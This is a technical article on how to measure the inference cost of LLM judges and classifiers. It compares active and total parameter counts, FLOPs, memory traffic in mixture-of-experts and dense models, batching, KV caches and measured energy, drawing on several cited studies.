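There are other possible causes. The low- and high-effort runs of the gpt-oss models used different serving builds, so effort may not be the only difference between them. For Qwen3.8-27B, the listed active parameter count is 1.4 billion below the figure in the model's name. If the count omits an output table of that size, the output step would add as much as 2.8 GFLOP per written token, nearly a third of the gap.

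The last column shows why so much of the ranking stayed the same. Even at high effort, four of the five models used most of their compute on reading, and all five read similar amounts, between about 1,750 and 1,950 tokens (reading compute divided by 2A). Because this shared input is long, differences in how much the models write have less effect on the ranking. On short items, such as single chat messages, the same differences in reasoning would change the ranking more.

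Shieldstral is an outlier. It generates one token and has almost the same active parameter count as Iris, but its 19.9 TFLOP is equivalent to processing about 2,900 input tokens. Attention to the cached policy may account for some of this compute, though the paper doesn't break the figure down.

### FARE-20B and the 70-billion-parameter judges

The claim that FARE-20B beats much larger judges while using nearly 20 times fewer active parameters is reported without token counts. Xu and colleagues trained FARE on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of evaluation, many involving mathematics, code and other reasoning. For each training example, the model wrote four judgments. The researchers discarded the wrong ones, fine-tuned the model on one of the correct ones, and repeated the process with the updated model on new examples. FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20b, and FARE-8B from a version of Qwen3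 8B.

One of the tests was JudgeBench, in which a judge compares two responses to a difficult question and picks the correct one. The judge evaluates every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and scores a point only if it picks the correct response both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Active parameters | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner-70B | 70B | 56.6% |
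| gpt-oss-20b (low effort) | 3.6B | 59.4% |
| J1-70B | 70B | 60.0% |
| FARE-20B, verdict only | 3.6B | 62.0% |
| FARE-20B | 3.6B | 64.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (low effort) | 5.1B | 70.3% |

FARE-20B scores 4.3 points higher than J1-70B, the better of the two dense judges. But gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of J1-70B before any evaluator training. Most of the advantage in active parameters therefore comes from OpenAI's base model, and FARE's training added 4.9 points at the same active count. The larger base model, gpt-oss-120b, scores six points higher than FARE-20B with 1.4 times the active parameters and no evaluator training.

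A 19-fold gap in active parameters means a 19-fold gap in compute per judgment only if the judges wrote about the same number of tokens. The paper and its appendices give no token counts for any judge, but indirect evidence suggests that FARE-20B wrote relatively little. Xu and colleagues ran the gpt-oss models at low effort, and FARE's base models write little reasoning. J1-70B and EvalPlanner-70B learned to think or plan before judging, so they may well write more.

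The verdict-only result offers firmer support. Without a critique or reasoning, FARE-20B writes only a few tokens and still scores 62.0%, above J1-70B. If the two prompts are of similar length, the dense J1-70B must use at least about 19 times as much compute, however little it writes. But on ProcessBench, which asks for the first mistake in a mathematical solution, giving only a verdict lowered FARE-20B's score from 84.4 to 73.3. FARE-8B, by contrast, improved on JudgeBench without the critique, from 55.7% to 60.0%.

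#### What 32 samples do to the comparison

Xu and colleagues also tried self-consistency with 32 samples on another benchmark, PPE Correctness. If FARE-20B writes 32 verdicts and a dense 70-billion-parameter judge writes one of the same length, the compute for writing is proportional to 32 × 3.6 = 115 for FARE-20B and 70 for the dense judge. FARE-20B then uses 1.6 times as much compute for writing, even though it has a nineteenth of the active parameters. The two use about the same amount when FARE-20B writes 19 samples.

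Total compute depends on whether the software processes the prompt once for all 32 samples or once for each sample. If it processes the prompt once, FARE-20B uses less compute than the dense judge until each verdict is about one and a half times as long as the prompt, because the dense judge needs so much compute to process the prompt. If it processes the prompt 32 times, FARE-20B uses 1.6 times as much compute as the dense judge at any length.

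The extra samples helped little. FARE-20B's largest gain on any part of the benchmark was 3.3 points, on general knowledge questions, and its score on one set of coding problems fell from 59.3 to 57.3. J1-70B, also with 32 samples, rose from 72.8 to 73.6 overall. A plot with active parameters on the horizontal axis would show these gains directly above the single-sample points, as if they had required no extra compute.

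The same problem arises for models that answer questions. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 0.7 billion active parameters that scores 91.9% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. To reach that score, the model writes 16 candidate solutions of up to 40,000 tokens each, then writes two more rounds of 16, each after reading the ends of earlier solutions. The total can approach two million tokens per problem.

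### Several costs at one active count

Comparing set-ups of a single judge holds the active parameter count constant. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer, covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, with and without reasoning. They also tried four additions to the version without reasoning: worked examples in the prompt, a rubric, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a vote over several samples.

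The paper estimates FLOPs using a formula with the same parts as the one above, but counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation instead of two. This halves the totals but leaves the ratios unchanged. The absolute figures also call for caution because the paper lists identical reading compute for all three model sizes. Ratios within one model are more reliable because the compute per token largely cancels.

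The 4B judge averaged 79.1% across the four categories without reasoning. The next table gives the gain from each change and its compute relative to that baseline, averaged over the categories. The last column gives the relative compute recalculated for a system that reads shared text only once.

| Set-up of the 4B judge | Gain in accuracy (points) | FLOPs as reported | FLOPs with shared text read once |
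|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over several samples | 0.9 | 3.00 | 1.4 |
| Seven worked examples | 4.5 | 8.16 | 1.4 |
| Rubric | 4.9 | 1.28 | 1.1 |
| Reference answer | 6.2 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Reasoning | 10.5 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

All of these set-ups, and the baseline, have the same number of active parameters, but on the reported figures the most compute-intensive uses more than eight times as much compute as the least. Reasoning looks efficient, since it brings more than twice the gain of seven worked examples with less than a quarter of the compute.

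The compute added by the examples depends on whether the server caches them. Jayarao and colleagues count the compute for rereading all seven with every item. But the examples come at the start of the prompt, so if they are the same each time, a server can cache them as it would a policy. Using the paper's formula and the dimensions of the 4B model, caching reduces the compute from 8.16 times the baseline to about 1.4 times. Most of the remaining compute above the baseline is attention, because each new token has to attend to thousands of cached ones.

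The compute counted for the vote is similarly high. A ratio of exactly 3.00 implies that the prompt is read three times, once for each sample. Sharing one reading among the samples lowers the ratio to about 1.4, although the vote still gains less than a point. The rubric could also take less compute, but the paper's prompt puts it after the two responses, where a cache can't reuse it. The estimate of 1.1 assumes that the rubric moves to the front.

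Reasoning remains the most accurate set-up, but with caching it uses more compute than any of the alternatives. Caching doesn't reduce its compute because the reasoning is new for every item. The figure for reference answers is too low because it omits the compute that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write them.

#### Where reasoning costs more and helps more

The results differ widely between categories. On ordinary chat, reasoning raised the 4B judge's compute by 47% and its accuracy by one point. On reasoning questions, it raised compute by 145% and accuracy by 19 points. On safety questions, the rubric reached 95.3% accuracy at 1.26 times the baseline compute, while reasoning reached 87.7% at 1.50 times.

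The smallest judge had the highest overhead. On reasoning questions, it used 4.28 times the baseline compute, compared with 2.45 times for the 4B model. Comparing the two by active parameters would therefore overstate how much compute the smaller model saves. Even with reasoning, the smallest judge still scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety, the score expected from choosing randomly between two answers.

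Jayarao and colleagues suggest using reasoning only for difficult items. The 4B judge was right both with and without reasoning on 93% of ordinary chat pairs, so reasoning left most verdicts there unchanged. On difficult chat, 23% of the verdicts were right only with reasoning and 4% only without it. A system that decides for each item whether to reason has no fixed number of tokens per judgment, and its average compute depends on the mix of items.

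Zhang and colleagues study this kind of routing and measure cost as tokens consumed. The possible gain from choosing the better mode for each item was smaller for larger judges, because they were already more accurate without reasoning. A token count is enough to compare two modes of one model, because A is the same in both, but it treats a token from a 1.7-billion-parameter judge as equal to one from an 8-billion-parameter judge. Active parameter count has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how many tokens a judge uses.

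### Asking one question at a time

A judge's compute also depends on how the developer divides the work into calls. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests this for Petri, a tool in which one model probes another over many turns for misaligned behaviour. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on about forty dimensions, by default all in one call. The researchers compared this with a judge that scores one dimension per call, using the same description of it.

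They checked one dimension, whether the tested model says it knows it is being evaluated. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 5's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.763 when it scored all dimensions at once and 0.815 when it scored only this one. Its average error fell from 1.97 points to 1.60, and its tendency to score about a point too low almost disappeared. GPT-5.4's correlation rose from 0.162 to 0.247, which is still too weak to be useful.

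Each model has the same active parameter count in both modes, so the count can't account for the improvement. The evidence is modest because the sample has only 65 transcripts, at least one judge had already flagged each of them, and the annotator could read the judges' scores and explanations while rating. A difference of 0.05 in correlation could be partly chance, although both models changed in the same direction.

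The compute needed for separate calls depends on whether they share a cached transcript. Suppose a transcript has 20,000 tokens, the instructions for each dimension take 300, and the judge generates 200 tokens per dimension. Forty separate calls would process 820,000 tokens if each processed the transcript again, but only 40,000 if the transcript were processed once and cached. Ahlqvist and colleagues put the transcript first in the prompt for this reason. For a policy judge, the policy needs to come first, because it stays the same while the conversation changes.

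*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports measured token counts for a similar choice. Its three judges graded answers either with a separate call for each criterion or with one call for the whole rubric. Separate calls tripled the prompt tokens but increased the output tokens by only 40% to 50%. With cached prompt tokens excluded, Luna processed 2.0 times as many tokens in total with separate calls, DeepSeek 1.8 times as many, and Gemini, which had no cached tokens, 2.4 times as many.

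## Memory traffic and batch size in dense and mixture-of-experts models

When a model generates text, the chip has to fetch each weight from memory before multiplying by it. With only a few sequences in the batch, fetching takes far longer than multiplying, so the amount of arithmetic often doesn't determine the cost of inference.

### Calculation time and reading time

Erdil begins with the simplest case, a dense model running on one chip with a short context. Suppose the model has N parameters of p bytes each, the batch has b tokens, and the chip performs C FLOPs per second and reads M bytes per second from memory. The chip can calculate with some weights while it reads the next ones, so a forward pass takes at least the longer of the two times:

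time = max(pN / M, 2Nb / C)

The reading time, pN/M, doesn't depend on b, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the batch. The calculation time, 2Nb/C, grows in proportion to b. The two are equal at the critical batch size:

b* = pC / (2M)

A model is memory-bound below this batch size and arithmetic-bound above it. N cancels out, so the critical batch size depends on the chip and the numerical precision but not on the size of the model.

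Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOPs per second and reads about 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so b* is about 300 with two bytes per weight. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a b* of 240 for Google's TPU v5e, or 120 if the weights take one byte each and the arithmetic stays at 16 bits. Specifications in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a technical report from the AI company StepFun, imply a b* of about 300 for Nvidia's H800 but only 37 for its H20, which has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed and slightly more memory bandwidth.

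At 16-bit precision, a dense judge with 8 billion parameters has 16 GB of weights, and an H100 takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time when the judge serves a single request. With 300 sequences in the batch, a forward pass still takes about 4.8 milliseconds but produces 300 tokens. The GPU time per token falls by a factor of about 300, while the active parameter count and the FLOPs per token stay the same.

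In prefill, the tokens of the prompt form the batch, so a single 2,000-token prompt puts a dense model well above b*. In decoding, each sequence contributes one token per pass, so reaching b* takes about 300 simultaneous requests, each with its own KV cache. *How To Scale Your Model* describes this as difficult outside bulk processing.

### How many experts a batch reads

In an MoE model, the reading time also depends on the batch, because the chip has to fetch every expert that at least one token uses.

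Erdil calculates the expected share of experts. With sparsity factor s, a given token skips a given expert with probability 1 − 1/s. If tokens choose independently and uniformly, all b tokens skip that expert with probability (1 − 1/s)^b. The expected share of experts read is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

For s = 8, the model reads 12.5% of the experts for a single token, 66% for a batch of 8, and 99% for a batch of 32. gpt-oss-20b has s = 8, and gpt-oss-120b has s = 32. The next table applies the formula to the weight counts in their model card and adds the attention weights and output table, which every pass reads.

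| Batch size | Experts read, gpt-oss-20b | Weights read, gpt-oss-20b | Experts read, gpt-oss-120b | Weights read, gpt-oss-120b | Ratio of weights read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 3.6B | 3% | 5.1B | 1.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 13.8B | 22% | 27.3B | 2.0 |
| 32 | 99% | 20.1B | 64% | 74.7B | 3.7 |
| 128 | 100% | 20.3B | 98% | 114.3B | 5.6 |

The ratio of the two models' memory traffic equals the ratio of their active parameters at a batch size of one, but by a batch size of 128 it equals the ratio of their total parameters.

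On average, each expert processes only b/s tokens, so each read of its weights is shared by fewer tokens than in a dense model. With s = 8 and b = 32, the chip reads practically every expert and uses each for about four tokens. An expert becomes arithmetic-bound at about b* tokens, so an MoE model needs a batch about s times larger than a dense model does. On an H100 at 16-bit precision, that means about 2,400 tokens for gpt-oss-20b and 9,600 for gpt-oss-120b. Above 9,600, arithmetic limits both models and the cost ratio returns to 1.4. The active parameter count is therefore a good guide to relative cost for very small and very large batches, but a poor one in between.

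This changes the comparison between FARE-20B, which has the architecture of gpt-oss-20b, and the dense 70-billion-parameter judges. At a batch size of 32, FARE-20B reads 20 billion weights per pass, compared with 70 billion for the dense judges, so its advantage per token is about 3.5-fold. The advantage returns to 19-fold, the ratio of active parameters, only at batch sizes of about 2,400 or more. FARE-20B does half as much arithmetic per token as the dense FARE-8B, but it reads more weights per pass at batch sizes of about four or more.

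In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) timed every MoE layer of Qwen3-30B at every decoding step on an H100. The model uses 8 of 128 experts per token. Average layer time rose linearly with the number of experts read. Their averages imply about 2.9 microseconds for each additional expert, almost exactly the time an H100 needs to read one expert's 9.4 MB of weights at full bandwidth.

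They then changed the routing to exploit this. Each token kept its three highest-scoring experts and took its other five from experts that the chip was already reading for other tokens. The average number of experts read fell from 48.8 to 25.1 and layer time fell by 39%, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. Every token still used eight experts, so the active parameter count did not change.

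### Uneven routing

Erdil's formula assumes that each token is equally likely to be routed to any expert, independently of the other tokens. If some experts are used more than others, or tokens in the same batch tend to be routed to the same experts, the chip reads fewer experts. The formula therefore gives something close to an upper limit on the number of experts read.

Real models fall below the uniform-routing prediction by varying amounts. For Qwen3-30B at a batch size of 16, uniform routing predicts 82 active experts, while Oncescu and colleagues measured an average of 48.8. Part of that gap arises because 16 was the maximum and some batches were smaller. Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues (2026), in *XShare*, found the formula close to their observations for DeepSeek-R1, at about 57 of 256 experts for a batch of 8 and 163 for a batch of 32.

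Neighbouring tokens of one text overlap most in the experts they use. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap for speculative decoding in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*. For four consecutive tokens, Qwen3-30B read 19.5 experts per layer, compared with 29.1 under uniform routing. Only about two of the ten experts saved were due to some experts being more popular than others, and the rest were due to consecutive tokens choosing the same experts.

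Even so, speculative decoding increases the number of experts read per pass, because eight requests, each with three proposed tokens in addition to the usual one, put 32 tokens in the batch. In ordinary decoding, the tokens in a batch come from different sequences and share fewer experts. Oncescu and colleagues note that similar inputs tend to share experts, so a judge that applies one rubric to many answers to the same question may read fewer experts than a general chat service.

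Uneven routing can also raise the cost of inference, because when the experts are spread over several GPUs, the others must wait for the GPU with the most work. Vankov and colleagues reduced the number of experts on the busiest GPU from 25.6 to 8.6 by choosing experts for the batch as a whole. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) also identifies this imbalance as a limit on how well large deployments scale.

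At a batch size of one, the active parameter count predicts the bytes read almost exactly, but the running time less well. Ranjan and colleagues found that the MoE layers of an 8-bit Qwen3-30B held two thirds of the weights that a token uses but took a third of the time on an H100. The software for the MoE layers achieved 45–49% of the chip's peak memory bandwidth, compared with 22–25% for the attention software.

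### Epoch AI's dense-equivalent sizes

Commercial services usually run at batch sizes between the two extremes. To generate text quickly, a provider splits the model across several GPUs. These must exchange results in every layer, which takes longer as the batch grows. The research institute Epoch AI gives the example of Llama 3.3 70B on eight H100s in an undated newsletter, probably from late 2024. With 300 sequences in the batch, the exchanges for the feed-forward layers alone would take 2.7 milliseconds per pass, compared with about 5 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Providers that want speed therefore keep the batch below its critical size, where memory traffic is the constraint.

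Epoch AI estimated how large a dense model would have to be to cost as much as a given MoE model under these conditions. Its worked example was GPT-4, using unofficial figures of 1.8 trillion total and 275 billion active parameters. It made three comparisons:

- In memory traffic, GPT-4 matches a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters, on the assumption that the batch uses every expert.
- In number of layers, which determines how often the GPUs have to wait for each other, it matches one with about 400 billion.
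- In the amount of data the GPUs exchange, it matches one with about 635 billion.

Assuming that memory and communication take about equal time, Epoch AI gave memory half the weight in a geometric mean and the other two a quarter each. This gave a dense-equivalent size of about 950 billion parameters, roughly half of GPT-4's total and 3.5 times its active count. More generally, Epoch AI estimated that in fast decoding with short contexts, an MoE model costs about as much as a dense model with 50% of its total parameters when s = 8, or 65% when s = 4. In prefill, or in slow decoding with large batches, arithmetic determines the cost, and GPT-4 costs as much as a dense model with 275 billion parameters.

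The equal weighting of memory and communication is a judgement, and Epoch AI based its estimates on models with 8 or 16 large experts, while newer models have many more. Extending its general formula to two newer models gives dense equivalents of about 11 billion parameters for gpt-oss-20b and 33 billion for gpt-oss-120b. The ratio of 3 between these estimates is probably more reliable than either estimate, and it is about twice the ratio of the models' active parameter counts.

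Erdil's fuller cost model, also produced at Epoch AI, includes a case where active parameter counts rank two models in the wrong order by cost. It compares DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, with the dense Llama 3 70B, both running on H100s with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding. At similar speeds of 116 and 107 tokens per second, the predicted cost per million tokens is $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3 and $0.27 for Llama, so DeepSeek-V3 costs about four times as much despite having about half the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3's batch size in this set-up is 247, far below the roughly 9,600 it would need to become arithmetic-bound.

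### The qs inequality

A sparse model usually performs better than a dense model with the same active parameter count, so comparing the two at equal active size may be unfair to the sparse one. In *The qs Inequality*, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), who work at the chip maker AMD, instead compare MoE models with dense models of equal quality. They define q as how many times larger the dense model's feed-forward weights must be than the MoE model's active ones to reach the same quality. Their s is the share of experts that each token uses, which is the inverse of Erdil's s, so the formula here uses k/E for k experts out of E.

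If the batch uses all the experts, the MoE model reads all its feed-forward weights, W, in each pass. Its active weights are W × k/E, so the dense model of equal quality has q × (k/E) × W. At equal batch sizes, the MoE model reads more per token whenever

q × k/E < 1

This is the case when the dense model of equal quality is smaller than the MoE model's total size.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena argue that MoE models have two disadvantages compared with dense models. The first is lower weight reuse. With B tokens in the batch, a dense model uses each weight it reads B times, but an MoE model that routes each token to k of its E experts uses each expert's weights only Bk/E times on average. The second is a smaller batch, because the idle experts occupy memory that could otherwise hold the KV caches of more sequences.

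They applied their cost model to four MoE models with contexts of 128,000 tokens on 64 GPUs, assuming q = 5.

| Model | Experts used | Largest batch, MoE / dense | Uses per weight read, MoE / dense | Dense throughput relative to MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 86 / 89 | 5.4 / 89 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 244 / 267 | 7.6 / 267 | 4.5 |
| Grok-1 | 2 of 8 | 127 / 114 | 32 / 114 | 1.6 |
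| Switch-C | 1 of 2,048 | does not fit | – | – |

Most of the loss comes from lower reuse. The smaller batch adds only 3% for Qwen3-235B and 13% for DeepSeek-V3, although the DeepSeek-V3 figure rises to 30% on 32 GPUs.

These throughputs are calculated, and the dense rivals are hypothetical. The value of q comes mainly from two published comparisons, which the authors convert into 3.7 and 5.3 using a scaling law in which a small difference in prediction error corresponds to a large difference in size. For the sparser models, the inequality tolerates large errors in q, since q would have to exceed 16 for Qwen3-235B and 32 for DeepSeek-V3 to reverse it. Grok-1 is harder to explain because it fails the inequality at q = 5. It should therefore read fewer feed-forward weights per token than its dense rival, yet the cost model still makes the dense rival 1.6 times as fast.

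The advantage also depends on context length. For DeepSeek-V3, it peaks at 5.3-fold at 16,000 tokens and disappears at 16 million, when only one sequence fits in memory. At 1,000 tokens, the dense model is about twice as fast because sending tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts takes 17 times as long as the MoE model's arithmetic.

Someone choosing between existing evaluators can measure agreement directly and compare the MoE model's total size with that of the dense model they are considering, so they don't need to estimate q. FARE-20B has 20.9 billion total parameters, well below the 70 billion of the large dense judges, so it reads fewer weights than they do at any batch size. It doesn't necessarily read fewer than FARE-8B at every batch size.

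### Memory for the experts and the cache

The hardware has to hold all of a model's experts in memory before it can read any of them. The moderation models Shieldstral and CoPE-B-A4B have the same active parameter count, but at 16-bit precision Shieldstral takes 7.6 GB and CoPE-B-A4B takes 50 GB. On an 80 GB GPU, they leave about 72 GB and 30 GB, respectively, for everything else. gpt-oss-120b would need 234 GB at that precision, or three such GPUs, although 4-bit weights would reduce this to about 58 GB.

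If a model doesn't fit on the GPU, the operator can keep some experts in main memory or on disk, where reading them takes much longer. *KEEP* (2026) describes a system that does this during prefill, records which experts the prompt uses most, and restricts decoding to those so that they fit on the GPU. This restriction changes the model's routing and could change an evaluator's agreement, so the evaluator's developer would need to measure agreement again under it.

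Batching doesn't reduce the amount of KV cache read per generated token. All the sequences in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache, which the chip reads for every token it generates. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 KB per token. With a context of 100,000 tokens, each sequence has 36 GB of cache, so with more than about seven sequences the chip spends longer reading caches than weights. At $2 per GPU-hour, reading the caches alone would cost about $6 per million generated tokens.

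Cache size depends on the design of the attention layers, which parameter counts don't reflect. StepFun calculated the theoretical decoding costs of its own Step-3 and several other models, choosing the cheapest suitable chips for each. The figures for Qwen3 32B at the two context lengths are calculated here from the component costs in StepFun's report.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Cache read per written token, 8K context | Cost per million tokens, 8K | Cost per million tokens, 32K |
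|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3 | 316B | 38B | 0.26 GB | $0.055 | $0.129 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | 0.79 GB | $0.062 | $0.193 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 0.29 GB | $0.068 | $0.211 |
| Qwen3 32B (dense) | 32B | 32B | 1.07 GB | $0.083 | $0.262 |

Qwen3 32B has by far the fewest total parameters but costs the most, while Step-3 has the most active parameters and costs the least. The cache only partly explains these differences, because DeepSeek-V3 reads nearly as little as Step-3 but its compressed cache requires much more arithmetic. Erdil finds that attention arithmetic, rather than memory, can limit such models once the context reaches about 10,000 tokens.

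StepFun has an interest in a comparison that favours Step-3, and it is generous to all the MoE models in assuming that their feed-forward layers are arithmetic-bound and that communication between GPUs takes no extra time. It proposes to achieve this by running attention and feed-forward layers on separate GPUs, so that the feed-forward GPUs can collect tokens from many sequences. It concedes that feed-forward costs for the sparsest models could double or triple on H800s in practice. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena are much less favourable to MoE models, largely because they assume smaller batches per expert and count communication time that doesn't overlap with calculation. A large provider may be able to approach StepFun's conditions, but a research group with one eight-GPU machine probably can't.

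### Which count tracks cost for an evaluator

The choice between active and total count matters when at least one of the evaluators is an MoE model.

| Use of the evaluator | Count that tracks cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight grading in large batches | Active | Nobody is waiting, so the operator can enlarge the batch until arithmetic sets the cost. |
| Single-pass classifier | Active, if each pass has enough tokens | The classifier only runs prefill, which handles many tokens at once. |
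| Judge reading long transcripts | Neither | Attention arithmetic and cache reading dominate, and both depend on the attention design. |
| Reasoning judge on a shared service | Total, until the caches outgrow the weights | Decoding dominates, and the batch uses most experts but gives each one few tokens. |
| Judge that must answer at once on one machine | Active for writing speed, total for memory | Each written token reads only its own experts, but all the experts have to fit. |

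Overnight grading can still fall short of the batch size that a very sparse model needs. DeepSeek-V3 would need to decode about 9,600 sequences at once. If each sequence has 2,500 tokens and each token takes about 60 KB of cache, which is Erdil's figure, the caches would fill 1.4 TB, or the memory of 18 H100s, before counting the weights. The shortfall matters little if the judge writes only a short verdict, because most of the cost is then in prefill.

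For classifiers, the difficult case is a short message with a cached policy. Suppose an H100 checks one 200-token message at 16-bit precision. Reading the weights takes at least 2.3 milliseconds for Shieldstral and about 15 for CoPE-B-A4B, because the 200 tokens together use nearly all of CoPE-B-A4B's experts. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds for either model. With 25 of these messages in one pass, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights for both models, so they take about the same time.

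The sequence length at which the cache becomes a reasoning judge's main source of memory traffic varies greatly between models. StepFun's figures imply that, with 100 sequences in the batch and 8-bit precision, the caches of the dense Qwen3 32B outgrow its weights at about 2,400 tokens per sequence, while those of DeepSeek-V3 do so at about 190,000. A few thousand tokens of reasoning would therefore make the parameter count a poor guide to cost for Qwen3 32B but not for DeepSeek-V3.

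On a single machine serving one request, active parameter count is a good proxy for the time taken to generate the verdict. With 4-bit weights on an H100, reading the weights for a 50-token verdict takes at least 27 milliseconds for gpt-oss-20b, 39 for gpt-oss-120b and 530 for a dense 70-billion-parameter judge, in proportion to their active parameters. The active count is less reliable for the prompt, because 2,000 tokens use practically all the experts in either gpt-oss model. For gpt-oss-120b, reading the weights then takes about 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 21. With a much shorter prompt, the model's total size would be the main influence on prefill time.

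## Measured energy, running time and price

Most of the compute figures in the previous sections are calculated rather than measured. Energy use, running time and price also depend on how efficient the software is and how busy the machine is, and the same models can rank differently on these measures.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) described this problem before MoE language models became common. It compared a standard transformer with the Universal Transformer, which reuses one set of weights at every layer, and the Switch Transformer, an early MoE model. The Universal Transformer looked efficient for its parameter count but inefficient for its FLOPs, because reusing weights reduces storage but not arithmetic. The Switch Transformer looked weak for its parameter count but strong for its FLOPs and speed. A researcher choosing which design to scale up would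 have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they compared the models by parameter count or by FLOPs.

Counting active parameters instead of total parameters resolves the disagreement for the Switch Transformer but not for the Universal Transformer, which uses each weight in several multiplications per token. The two-FLOP rule counts only one of them.

### Energy

OLMoE is an open MoE model with about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion. Of two related dense models, OLMo-1B roughly matches its active parameter count and OLMo-7B its total. In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) found that OLMoE used up to 54% more energy than OLMo-1B, but substantially less than OLMo-7B. Active parameter count therefore predicted OLMoE's energy use better than total parameter count did, but underestimated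 it by as much as a third.

The researchers read the GPUs' energy counters while each model processed 1,024 examples, and averaged three runs. Their servers had Nvidia A6000, A6000 Ada and A100 GPUs, but the researchers don't specify which ran OLMoE. They used batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, and the gap between OLMoE and OLMo-1B was wider at larger ones.

They traced the extra energy to the fused kernel, the GPU program that runs the experts' calculations. It was 20% slower than the equivalent matrix multiplication in the dense model at a batch size of 1, and 63% slower at a batch size of 8. The router added very little time. Inefficient code may not be the whole explanation. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token, so under uniform routing a batch of eight tokens would read about two thirds of the experts, and a better kernel wouldn't remove that memory traffic.

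#### Newer software and hardware

Later studies give only indirect evidence on whether the gap has narrowed, because they tested other models. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the Qwen 3 family on Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs with a more recent version of vLLM, running each model at its most energy-efficient settings. The MoE model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter model, whereas the ratio of active parameters would predict more than 10 times less.

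The largest Qwen 3 model used more energy per token than the dense model, even though it has fewer active parameters (22 billion versus 32 billion). Chung and colleagues attribute this to its 235 billion total parameters, which require more GPUs to hold.

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, found that larger batches substantially narrowed the energy gap between MoE and dense models on H100 and H200 GPUs, whereas Fernandez and colleagues had found the opposite trend. The two studies probably measured different overheads. At small batch sizes, the MoE models in the later study used energy on fixed work, such as launching many small operations, and larger batches spread that work over more tokens. Fernandez and colleagues used a vLLM feature that had already removed most of the launch overhead, but the slow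 expert kernel remained. Software can reduce the energy penalty for MoE models, but neither later study shows that the penalty has disappeared for a model like OLMoE.

In one measurement, an MoE model used less energy than its active parameter count would suggest. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, reports that Mixtral used roughly as much energy per token as a dense 8-billion-parameter model in the TokenPowerBench benchmark. Mixtral has about 13 billion active parameters, so it does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as the dense model and reads at least 1.6 times as many weights. Differences in set-up may explain the result, or the review may be using "roughly" loosely.

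Software can also change a single model's energy use by several times. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) compares four ways of running Phi-MoE on an Apple M2 Ultra. During prefill, the least efficient used up to 7.37 times as much energy per token as the paper's own system.

#### Energy per judgment

The two-FLOP rule assigns the same compute to each token an evaluator reads or writes, but the measured energy can differ greatly between the two. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B on an H200 with a batch of 16 requests, each with about 4,000 tokens of context. Lengthening the output from 10 to 512 tokens raised the batch's energy from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules, or from 74 to 371 joules per request.

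These figures imply that each additional written token used about 0.6 joules. The remaining 68 joules per request covered the prompt and some fixed set-up work, or less than 0.02 joules per prompt token. A written token therefore used about 35 times as much energy as a prompt token. Larger batches would reduce this ratio, but FLOPs probably understate how much more energy a reasoning judge uses than a single-pass classifier.

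Energy per output token is a misleading basis for comparing evaluators. As outputs grew longer in the same experiment, energy per request rose fivefold, but energy per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules because the energy used to process the prompt was spread over more tokens.

Long reasoning also increases the energy used per generated token. Chung and colleagues ran the dense Qwen 3 32B with reasoning off for ordinary conversation and on for difficult problems.

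| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Conversation, no reasoning | Problem solving, reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens written | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Energy per written token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

The longer responses filled the GPU's memory with cached keys and values, leaving room for fewer requests at once. Multiplying active parameters by tokens written would predict an 11-fold increase in energy use, about half what the researchers measured.

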